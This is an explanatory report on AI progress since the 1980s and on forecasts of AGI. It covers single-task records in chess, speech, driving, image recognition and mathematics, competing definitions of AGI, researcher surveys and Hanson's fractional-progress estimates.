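# The pace of AI progress since the 1980s and forecasts of when AGI will arrive

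## What counts as progress toward general AI, and what a timeline forecast states

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do things that people need intelligence to do, such as understanding speech, planning a journey or proving a theorem. For most of the field's history, each system did one such thing. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or beats skilled people across nearly all cognitive work. A timeline is a forecaster's estimate of when AGI or a similar milestone will arrive, given as probabilities for different years.

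"Progress toward general AI" and "timeline forecast" are both less precise terms than they seem. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same about its new model, GPT-6 Astra. The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists.

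### AI in the 1980s

The AI that companies bought in the 1980s consisted largely of expert systems. These combined a knowledge base of if–then rules, which engineers had gathered from human specialists, with an inference engine that chained the rules together to reach a conclusion. One of the best known, XCON, saved Digital Equipment Corporation millions of dollars by working out which components each computer it sold needed, but it could do only that task. Expert systems generally did not learn from the cases they handled, so engineers had to write more rules by hand for every new product, and large rule sets became hard to maintain. The systems could also produce nonsense in cases the engineers had not foreseen, because they had no common sense to check their answers against.

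Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982, a ten-year programme to build parallel computers that worked by logical inference. Its planners hoped for machines that would hold conversations, translate languages and interpret pictures. The engineers built working parallel machines, but the project ended without achieving those aims.

The commercial side failed sooner. Much AI software ran in Lisp, a programming language that ordinary computers handled slowly, and firms such as Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. sold workstations designed for it. The market was always small (perhaps 7,000 machines in all by 1988), and it collapsed in 1987 because general-purpose workstations could by then run Lisp well enough at a much lower price. Lisp Machines went bankrupt that year. Around the same time, DARPA, the US military's research agency, cut its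 spending on AI. At a conference in 1984, Roger Schank, a researcher who had lived through a slump in the 1970s, had warned of pessimism among researchers, then in the press, followed by a severe loss of funding. The term "AI winter" came from that meeting and remained in use.

Interest in neural networks revived during the same years. A neural network is a set of simple connected units whose connection strengths change as it processes examples, so nobody has to write the rules. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how well backpropagation could train networks with intermediate layers. The method calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts the connections accordingly. At first, slow computers and small datasets mostly limited it to tasks like reading handwritten digits, but today's language models descend from this work.

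AI revenue slumped in the late 1980s while new methods were getting started, so the pace of progress since that decade depends on the starting date chosen. A record that starts at the height of the Lisp boom includes a crash and years of recovery, while one that starts in 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests by wide margins, shows almost continuous progress. The starting date also affects how quickly expert forecasts appear to have changed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined answers gave even odds that machines could outdo people at every task by 2047. The matching date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, so 13 of the 14 years by which the forecast moved closer came between the last two surveys.

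### Four things that people call progress

Progress in the plainest sense is better performance on tasks. Researchers usually measure performance with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer software. A score can also depend on the software around the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments, the AGI Society lists Astra at 62.7% with the testers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests.

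Generality, as distinct from performance, is how many different tasks one system can do. XCON performed excellently but had no generality. A company's systems can also cover a wider range of tasks together than any one of them can alone. The AGI Society gives an example from September 2026, when OpenAI reported that an unreleased model had generated a proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that Astra had then formalised and verified it. This is considerable evidence of what OpenAI can build, but the discovery does not count as Astra's achievement.

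*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score for generality based on ten broad abilities from the psychology of human intelligence, each weighted 10%. AI models are tested with tasks adapted from those that psychologists give to people. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, but both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. Stronger models have since replaced them. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that a simple average lets strength in one ability hide the complete absence of another. A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on the tenth averages 90%, but it scores zero if the ten scores are multiplied together and the tenth root is taken. Both are valid, but the first measures average ability and the second shows whether any ability is missing entirely. A missing ability can matter a great deal in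 practice, since a person who couldn't form new memories would struggle in most jobs whatever their average score.

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, want to test AI systems on ten mental faculties and give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. They would report where a system falls among those people on each faculty, so that gaps stay visible instead of being hidden in a single total. They acknowledge that good tests are still scarce for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking), which makes the proposal difficult to carry out.

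In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI improves in sudden jumps on narrow groups of tasks or gradually across many at once. Experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of AI output on over 6,000 work tasks. Improvement was mostly gradual and broad. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The sample included only text-based tasks that a language model could in principle attempt, so the finding concerns breadth within office work and has little bearing on physical work such as plumbing.

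People also measure progress by inputs such as computing power, data, money and researchers, largely because these are comparatively easy to count. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) mention proposals to define AGI itself by an amount of computation, but call the idea crude because the same input can yield quite different abilities. The gain in ability from a tenfold increase in computing power therefore has to be measured separately.

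The fourth sense is economic effect, which can lag far behind the others. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, an international panel that reports every five years, published its third assessment in 2026. The panel's conclusions include that the pace of the past five years was unprecedented and that investment in AI infrastructure is propping up parts of the US economy (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). Yet the panel also wrote that AI "is not yet paying its way" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). These findings are compatible because building data centres adds to the economy whether or not anyone earns the money back.

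Sarma and colleagues separate three moments that forecasters tend to conflate: when a capability first exists, when people widely use it, and when it measurably changes productivity or employment. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so the delay may be much shorter for AI. Still, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 do not necessarily disagree.

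### AGI, HLMI and FAOL

People pursued general AI before the term AGI existed. Burnell and colleagues trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that rival the human brain and are usable wherever a job would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, one of Burnell's co-authors, independently coined it in 2001. Definitions have multiplied since. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of most economically valuable work. Hendrycks and colleagues define it by the cognitive range and skill of a well-educated adult, deliberately excluding physical abilities and specialised professional know-how.

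Surveys of AI researchers mostly use two other terms. Grace and colleagues define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point at which machines, without human help, can do every task better than people and at lower cost. They define full automation of labour (FAOL) in the same way, but for every occupation instead of every task. The researchers told respondents to set aside jobs where being human is the qualification, such as jury service, and to think about feasibility rather than adoption. Respondents expected FAOL decades later than HLMI, although the two milestones sound almost identical.

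Specialists sometimes misstate these definitions. Sarma and colleagues write that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey's instructions rule out a deployment requirement. (Language models drafted most of that report's prose, and the human authors checked it.) Grace and colleagues acknowledge that some survey respondents may have made the same mistake. The abbreviation HLMI also has more than one meaning. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the 2016 survey, it has the "every task" meaning. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reported a 2019 survey, it stood for "human-level machine intelligence" in one group's questions and had a lower bar, requiring only that machines collectively beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks.

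Whether a system counts as AGI depends heavily on how the definition is worded. In June 2026, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* set out the definition used by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI experts and experienced forecasters. The system must be on sale and must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. A product that did all desk work better than nearly every human professional, at three times the cost, but could not wire a house would meet this definition. It would not meet the definition of HLMI or FAOL, because it would cost more than human workers and could not do the wiring.

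| Definition | What the machines must match or beat | Physical work counts? | Limit on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult's cognitive abilities | No | None |
| AGI, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* | 90th-percentile professionals, on at least 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | No | Five times human cost |
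| HLMI, Grace and colleagues | Human workers at every task | Yes | Below human cost |
| FAOL, Grace and colleagues | Human workers in every occupation | Yes | Below human cost |

### Exponential growth and doubling time

Many quantities in AI grow by a roughly constant factor each year rather than by a constant amount. Growth of this kind is exponential, and its doubling time is the time the quantity takes to double. If the doubling time is *d* days, a year contains 365/*d* doublings, so the quantity grows each year by a factor of

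2^(365/*d*).

A quantity that doubles every 365 days grows by a factor of 2 per year. The yearly factor is about 1.4 for a doubling time of 730 days and about 4.1 for 180 days. Over five years, growth compounds to a factor of 32 with a 365-day doubling time and more than 1,100 with a 180-day doubling time.

The average doubling time of a growing quantity depends on the starting date only if the growth rate has changed. Suppose a quantity doubled every five years from 1985 to 2015 and every year from 2015 to 2025. Its average doubling time would be two and a half years measured from 1985 (16 doublings in 40 years), but one year measured from 2015. Projecting either figure forward assumes that growth will continue at that rate, and a score with a maximum of 100% cannot keep doubling. A doubling in one measure of progress also does not imply a doubling in others, so twice the computing power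 may not produce twice the performance, and is even less certain to produce twice the income.

### How to read a timeline

A timeline usually takes the form of a cumulative probability curve, which gives the chance that the milestone will have happened by each year. For example, a forecaster in 2026 might give AGI a 25% chance by the end of 2030, 50% by the end of 2040 and 75% by the end of 2070. She then thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive by the end of 2030, in the following decade, in the three decades after that, or later still or never. Her median forecast is 2040, and a newspaper would probably report that she "expects AGI in 2040", although she gives only a 25% chance that it arrives between 2031 and 2040.

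Her curve also implies how she should update if AGI does not arrive. If 2030 ends without it, she must drop the 25% probability she gave to arrival by then and scale up the remaining 75% to total 100%. The chance of AGI by 2040 falls from 50% to 25/75, or one in three. Her new median is the year when the old curve reached 62.5%, which is about 2055 if the curve runs straight between 2040 and 2070. Her median has moved back fifteen years only because she learned that AGI did not come early. A forecaster may therefore keep moving her date back and still be consistent.

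Grace and colleagues asked each survey respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's answers, and averaged the curves. The average can describe a view that nobody holds. For example, if one person gives 10% by 2040 and another gives 90%, the average is 50%. A gamma distribution also eventually reaches 100%, so it can't include a chance that general AI never arrives.

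A usable forecast states a milestone, a date with its probability, and any conditions. For example, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately and substantially slows development. By that term they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Repeating this forecast as "AGI in 2027" changes the milestone and omits both the probability and the condition.

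This report addresses three questions. The first is how much progress AI has made since the 1980s, and in which of the four senses. The second is how soon AGI will arrive, under a stated definition and with a stated probability. The third is whether the large increase in AI papers published since the 1980s reflects better research or mainly more of it.

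## Records on single tasks from the 1980s to 2026

The longest records of AI performance cover single tasks, because machines could play chess or transcribe speech decades before any one system could attempt a range of work. Two studies help in judging whether such records rose steadily or in jumps. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) collected historical data on six areas of computing, including game playing and machine learning. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), from the research group AI Impacts, searched 38 technological trends for sudden jumps and measured each jump in years, so that a record that gained as much in one year as it normally would in eleven had made a ten-year jump.

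### Chess

Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which only the difference between two players matters. If one player's rating is *d* points above the other's, that player's expected score per game, with a draw worth half a point, is

1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

For *d* = 400 the exponent is −1, so the stronger player's expected score is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91 points per game. Each further 400 rating points multiplies the odds by ten, so a lead of 800 rating points gives an expected score of about 0.99.

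According to Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, the best chess programs of 1980 had ratings of around 2,000, which is the level of a good club player. In 1988 Deep Thought, a machine built by graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University, reached about 2,550 on the US scale and beat a grandmaster in a tournament. Its successor, IBM's Deep Blue, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½ in 1997. Programs kept improving, and Grace gives the top rating in July 2020 as 3,558. The highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. The gap of 676 points implies an expected score of about 98% for the machine, though the comparison is rough because engines now earn their ratings almost entirely against other engines.

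Over the four decades to 2013, chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year. With a 50-point lead, the best program of one year would score only about 57% against the best of the year before. But at that rate, programs go from scoring 9% against a human opponent of constant strength to scoring 91% in 16 years. People who remembered computers as weak players therefore saw Deep Blue's victory as sudden, although it followed decades of fairly even progress.

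AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump equal to more than ten years of earlier progress between 1984 and 2018 on the list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against one another on standard hardware. The most notable jump was equal to four years of progress and came in 2008, when the association started using faster computers at about the same time as a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Deep Blue ran on special-purpose chips and never appeared on the list, so the list can't show whether it was ahead of the trend. Grace saw almost no progress between the 2008 jump and 2013, but *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reports that Stockfish, a leading engine, gained 379 points on another rating list between its 2013 and 2021 versions, or about 47 a year.

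Chess progress has therefore been steady when measured in Elo points. Grace warns that the unit matters, because as a program's speed keeps doubling, the number of positions it examines grows exponentially while its rating rises roughly linearly. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) found the same pattern in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, where linear improvement took exponentially more computing power.

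### Speech recognition

The US government began running common tests of speech recognisers in 1987. The standard measure is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. In an early test, people read out questions about naval ships from a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Sphinx, a Carnegie Mellon system from 1988, had an error rate of about 4% when it used statistics on which words tend to follow which, and about 29% without them.

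Once systems did well on one kind of speech, testers moved to a harder kind, from prepared sentences to newspaper text, news broadcasts and telephone conversations. Error rates therefore fell on each test, then started high again on the next. Telephone conversations were particularly difficult, and in 2011 a conventional system still had an error rate of 27.4% on one test of them. Microsoft researchers cut that by about a third, to 18.5%, by using a deep neural network (one with many layers) to recognise the sounds. By 2016 Microsoft had reached 5.9% on a related test, about the same as the professional transcribers it hired for comparison.

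Grace concluded in 2013 that several forms of machine learning had made "steeply diminishing" progress in percentage accuracy over recent decades, although some vision tasks had begun to improve faster. This was a reasonable reading of the data at the time, but AI Impacts later noted that machine learning had since progressed faster. Speech recognition improved slowly for a long period, then more quickly after 2011.

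Matching people on one test did not mean matching them on all speech. In 2020, four years after Microsoft's result, researchers at Stanford University tested five commercial speech recognisers on interviews with Black and white Americans. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

### Driving

In 1987 a five-tonne Mercedes van drove itself at up to 96 km/h along an autobahn with no other traffic. Ernst Dickmanns and his group in Munich had fitted it with cameras and computers that tracked the edges of the lane. Two years later, Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon instead trained a small neural network, ALVINN, on artificial pictures of roads. It learned to choose among 45 steering directions from a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and readings from a laser range finder. It steered a van along a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second, slower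 than walking pace.

Motorway driving improved quickly. In 1995 a car from Dickmanns's group travelled from Munich to Denmark and back, doing about 95% of the driving itself, and a person had to step in every 9 km on average. When DARPA offered a prize in 2004 for crossing about 230 km of desert without a driver, the best vehicle managed 12 km, though anyone extrapolating from progress up to 1995 might have expected driverless cars by 2005. Five vehicles finished a similar course the following year. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Robotaxis now carry paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities, and Waymo alone gave more than 14 million rides in 2025.

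The technology may have improved more evenly than this record of early success, a long stall and sudden arrival suggests. Waymo told California's regulators that its test drivers took over about once every 21,000 km in 2019. The Munich car needed help every 9 km in 1995, so this is an improvement of roughly 2,300 times, or a doubling about every two years. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the Munich car was an experiment on motorways, while Waymo drove on city streets that it had mapped in advance and decided for itself which interventions to count. Two points also can't establish that the improvement was steady, but they suggest why the public saw so little for so long. A car that needs help every 900 km still requires a full-time driver, just like one that needs help every 9 km, and most of the economic value arrives only when nobody has to sit behind the wheel.

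### Image recognition

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a neural network to read handwritten digits from US postal codes, and it got about 5% of new digits wrong. Photographs of ordinary objects were much harder, and comparable figures for them begin only in 2010 with the ImageNet contest. Systems had to assign each photograph to one of 1,000 categories, such as breeds of dog, and made an error if the correct category was not among their five best guesses.

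| Year | Winner's error rate | Fall in percentage points | Share of previous errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – | – |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 2012 | 15.3% | 10.5 | 41% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 3.6 | 24% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 5.0 | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 3.1 | 46% |
| 2016 | 3.0% | 0.6 | 17% |
| 2017 | 2.3% | 0.7 | 23% |

The 2012 winner was AlexNet, a deep neural network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained on two graphics cards. AI Impacts found that it was not a jump of more than ten years' progress, though many histories of AI treat it as the great leap of the period. As the table shows, the error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points in 2011 and by 10.5 in 2012, so AlexNet made a little over four years' progress in one year, or nearly six years' if progress is measured by the share of errors removed. That put it three to five years ahead of the trend,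 which is based on only two earlier contests.

Looking for single jumps can also miss a lasting change of pace, which was more important in this case. Each year from 2012 to 2015, the ImageNet winner cut the error rate by at least a fifth, and the largest proportional cut came in 2015, three years after AlexNet. By then the error rate was below the roughly 5% that a trained human volunteer had scored. Some of that success was specific to the test. Leading systems were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on new photographs that Berkeley researchers gathered in 2019 by closely following the original procedure.

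### Mathematics up to 2026

AI has recently progressed fastest in mathematics. FrontierMath is a benchmark of problems whose answers a computer can check. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. When the research organisation Epoch AI released the benchmark in November 2024, the best models solved under 2% of it. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* found in October 2025 that 57% of the problems had been solved at least once by any model. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives the best score as 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, far ahead of most forecasts.

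Such a rise is hard to interpret in percentages, because they bunch up near 0 and 100. Odds, which underlie Elo ratings, are more informative here. A score of 2% means odds of 1 to 49 of solving a problem, while 40% means 2 to 3 and 94% means about 16 to 1. The odds improved by a factor of about 33 in the first thirteen months and about 24 in the next nine, so the monthly rate of improvement increased moderately.

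Part of the later gain may come from corrections to the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting most of those problems and removing twelve. Errors in an answer key can cause correct solutions to be marked wrong, so the older scores may have been too low. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to some of the problems. The hardest tier is also small. GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6% there corresponds to 40 correct answers on the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private.

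Open problems are a stronger test because nobody knows the answers in advance. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, proves that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down in finite time even when the flow starts out smooth. The question had been open for roughly 90 years and carried a $1 million prize. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents worked on it for about 88 hours under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

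The 88 hours do not include all the human work that came before. According to Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked on the problem with AI models for almost a year and had a breakthrough in August. OpenAI started its run after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on the drafts that he and Alpöge had entered into Codex, the company's coding tool, and says he got no answer. The proof is correct either way, but the dispute makes it harder to know how much the agents found independently.

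The Riemann hypothesis, an even more famous problem, was solved ten weeks later. It dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are distributed. In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* had reported that neither humans nor AI had made progress on it. On 20 November, Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which is probably more than people have ever written in the language, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

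The proof was too long for anyone to read in a day, but the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Volunteers confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that several independently written proof checkers accept it. Mathematicians therefore know that the hypothesis is true but do not yet understand why. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that Alpöge guided Claude for months, whereas OpenAI had obtained most of the 377 mathematical results it released in October from a single prompt each.

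Ordinary mathematicians have also taken up AI. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that in August 2026, 25% of mathematics preprints (papers posted before peer review) acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April. Only 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

### Whether narrow successes add up

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards, argued that success on one task need not be a first step towards general intelligence. He liked his brother Stuart's comparison to the first monkey to climb a tree, which got closer to the moon but made no progress towards landing there. Dreyfus thought people handle everyday situations by sensing what is relevant, a skill that comes from having a body and living among other people. He doubted that any collection of facts and rules could replace it.

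Chess fits his argument well. Deep Blue combined a very fast search through possible moves with chess knowledge that its builders had tuned by hand, and nobody turned it into a system that could do much else. Its rating was therefore a poor measure of progress towards AGI, though it measured progress in chess accurately.

Image and speech recognition turned out differently, because the deep neural networks that won those contests also worked on language. Researchers then trained single models on very large amounts of text and images. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model of that name filling in online forms, doing research, analysing scientific data and building websites. The same model formalised the Navier–Stokes proof and, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, accepts images as well as text. This is strong evidence against Dreyfus's argument as a general rule, since some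 narrow successes did lead to broad ability. A defender of Dreyfus could reply that everything on this list happens on a screen, and that specialised systems still play the best chess and drive the taxis. The argument is still useful as a warning that a record on one task is not enough to tell whether the method behind it will extend to others. The 1997 chess record, for example, was far more impressive than anything neural networks had done by then, but it was a worse guide to what came later.

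The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but could hardly match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving around. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that people find perception and movement effortless because they evolved over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and only feels difficult.

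Perception no longer fits the paradox so well after the progress on images and speech, but physical skill still does. In December 2025, when the best models scored 40% on FrontierMath, the winning entry in the BEHAVIOR contest scored 26% on 50 household chores, even with partial credit and in a simulated home. No robot can yet take over the ordinary work of a plumber or electrician in an unfamiliar house.

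Evolution may be only part of the reason. The internet supplied an enormous amount of text for training, but robots have no comparable store of recorded movements. A model can also attempt a proof thousands of times and let a computer discard the failures, while a robot practising on real pipes has to work in real time and may cause damage. If these are the main obstacles, robots could catch up fairly quickly with more data and better simulators. But if Moravec was right about how hard physical skills are, milestones that include physical work, such as HLMI and FAOL, could arrive long after AI can do nearly all desk work.

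## Experts' estimates of how much of the distance has been covered

A record on one task, such as a chess rating, gives little idea of how far AI still has to go before it can do everything people can. Researchers who have spent decades in a field might have a better idea. The economist Robin Hanson asked such researchers how far their own field had moved towards human-level ability in the past twenty years, and used their answers to estimate how long the rest would take. He reported the results in *AI Progress Estimate*, a blog post he wrote in 2012 and extended until 2017.

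Hanson worked in AI from 1985 to 1993. When he attended a 2012 conference on probability in AI, he guessed that this area had covered 5–10% of the distance in about twenty years, without speeding up. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed.

### From a fraction to a number of years

Suppose a field covers a fraction *f* of the distance in *T* years. At the same speed the whole distance takes *T*/*f* years, so the remaining time is

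*T*/*f* − *T* = *T*(1 − *f*)/*f*.

For *T* = 20 and *f* = 5%, this is 20 × 0.95/0.05 = 380 years. For *f* = 10% it is 180 years, so a veteran who can't say whether the fraction is 5% or 10% is uncertain by 200 years. The result is very sensitive to *f* when *f* is small, with 1% giving 1,980 years and 20% giving 80.

AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* lists the answers he collected:

| Year | Respondent | Field | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
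|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A few conference attendees | Probability in AI | 5–10% | None |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | – |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | – |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | – |
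| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early human vision | 5% | Slower |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | – |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster in last 2–3 years |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in last 5 years |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | – |
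| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster in last 5 years |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Human-understandable explanation | Under 0.5% | – |

Hanson asked respondents about their field as it was defined twenty years earlier, because they might otherwise redefine it around the parts that had gone well. The estimates still aren't fully comparable. Meese, for example, studies human vision, so his 5% may describe how well scientists understand the brain rather than how well machines see.

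The answers on pace changed over the years. Nobody reported a speed-up in 2012. Of the four people who did report one, three answered in 2015 or 2016 and said it had happened within the previous five years. Deep neural networks began to win speech and image contests at roughly that time.

### The same question in a larger survey

The 2016 survey of machine learning researchers asked almost the same question. The main difference was that each person judged progress over the whole time since they had entered their field. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) applied the formula to both sets of answers and counted the remaining years from 2020.

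| Respondents | Median years remaining from 2020 |
|---|---|
| Hanson's sample (about 15 people) | 372 |
| 2016 survey, all usable answers (107) | 36 |
| – at least 20 years in the field (8) | 142 |
| – at least 10 years in the field (38) | 86 |
| – under 10 years in the field (69) | 24 |
| – answering about machine learning as a whole | 32 |
| – answering about a narrower subfield | 44 |

The figure of 372 years is less precise than it looks, because it is calculated from an answer of 5%. In 2012 that answer implied 380 more years, and eight of them had passed by 2020.

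Much of the gap between 372 and 36 comes from differences in experience. Under the formula, 11% progress after five years in a field implies about 40 more years, while 11% after twenty years implies about 160. AI Impacts suggests that newcomers might report as much progress as veterans because most of it happened recently, when both groups were in the field, or because newcomers overrate what they have seen. The first explanation fits the finding that 67% of the 2016 respondents thought their field was accelerating. It also undermines the formula, which is correct only if the pace stays constant.

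Experience doesn't explain everything, because the 2016 veterans' estimates still came to 142 years. But there were only eight of them, and the two surveys covered different fields. Hanson's included knowledge representation and analogical reasoning, which nobody in the 2016 sample named. Grace had already suggested in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* (2015) that Hanson's small sample might have happened to include slow subfields or researchers who were hard to impress.

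The answers are also not very consistent with each other. The medians imply that machine learning as a whole will reach human level twelve years before its typical subfield does, which is implausible, so the answers are better read as impressions than as measurements.

### What 372 more years at the same rate would require

A further problem with extrapolating over centuries is that the computing power available to AI researchers grew roughly a thousandfold in the twenty years before Hanson's first answers. If a field covered 5% of the distance during that time, projecting the same rate of progress over 372 years assumes that computing power will keep growing as fast.

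Historically, the price of computation fell tenfold about every 7.7 years and the world economy grew by about 3.5% a year. Over 372 years, those rates would multiply the computation a dollar buys by about 10^48 and the money available by about 10^5, so the largest training run would grow by a factor of around 10^53. OpenAI's GPT-3, a leading language model in 2020, took roughly 10^23 operations to train, so the largest run would then use about 10^76 operations.

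This is an absurd amount. Evolution produced human intelligence without a designer, and a common rough estimate is that all the nervous systems in its history performed 10^41 operations. Even perfectly efficient conventional computers, running on all the sunlight that has ever reached the Earth, could perform only about 10^55 elementary operations. It is much more plausible that the share of the distance covered does not grow in a straight line.

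Money growing at compound interest behaves the same way. One dollar growing at 10% a year takes 121 years to reach $100,000, a tenth of $1 million. Hanson's formula would then predict almost 1,100 more years to reach the full million, but it takes only 24. Progress in AI could be similarly concentrated near the end if each step needs a fixed multiple of the resources the previous one needed. Evolution is a rough parallel, since chimpanzees appeared after more than 99% of evolutionary history had passed, yet few people would rate their abilities as 99% of the way to ours.

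The objection is strong against the estimate of 372 years but weaker against shorter ones. The same calculation gives about 10^43 operations for 142 years, which is high but no longer ridiculous, and about 10^28 for 36 years. The objection also doesn't provide a date, because a curve that bends upwards could do so in ten years or in a hundred.

A defender of the long estimate could argue that researchers mainly lack ideas, not computing power, so extra computers would sit idle and the figure of 10^76 would be irrelevant. Hanson can't easily make this argument, however, because he has suggested that better hardware is what allows researchers to find better algorithms. He could correctly point out that growth in computing must slow long before 372 years are up, and that progress might slow with it, but then the speed of the past twenty years would be no guide to the next few centuries.

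Hanson defends his approach in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019). He argues that researchers think abstractly and forget the messy details when they give a date for AI in general, but remember every obstacle they failed to overcome when they look back on twenty years of work on one problem. He adds that researchers gave much later dates when asked about job losses than when asked when computers could do nearly everything, and concludes that their direct forecasts deserve little trust.

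The inconsistency is real, but the 2016 survey is evidence against the rest of his explanation. If thinking about their own field led researchers to give longer estimates, the whole sample should have given them. Instead, answers to the progress question implied 36 years from 2020, the same as the median when researchers gave a date directly. Only those with long experience gave much longer estimates.

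Hanson also argues that innovation mostly consists of many small improvements, so a sudden leap to human-level AI is unlikely. He may well be right, and the AI Impacts finding that AlexNet was only a few years ahead of trend supports his argument. But progress can be smooth and still accelerate, as compound interest does. Hanson also said that past experience would stop being relevant if the "regime" changed, meaning the kinds of problems, tools, people and incentives in the field.

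### How the estimates have held up

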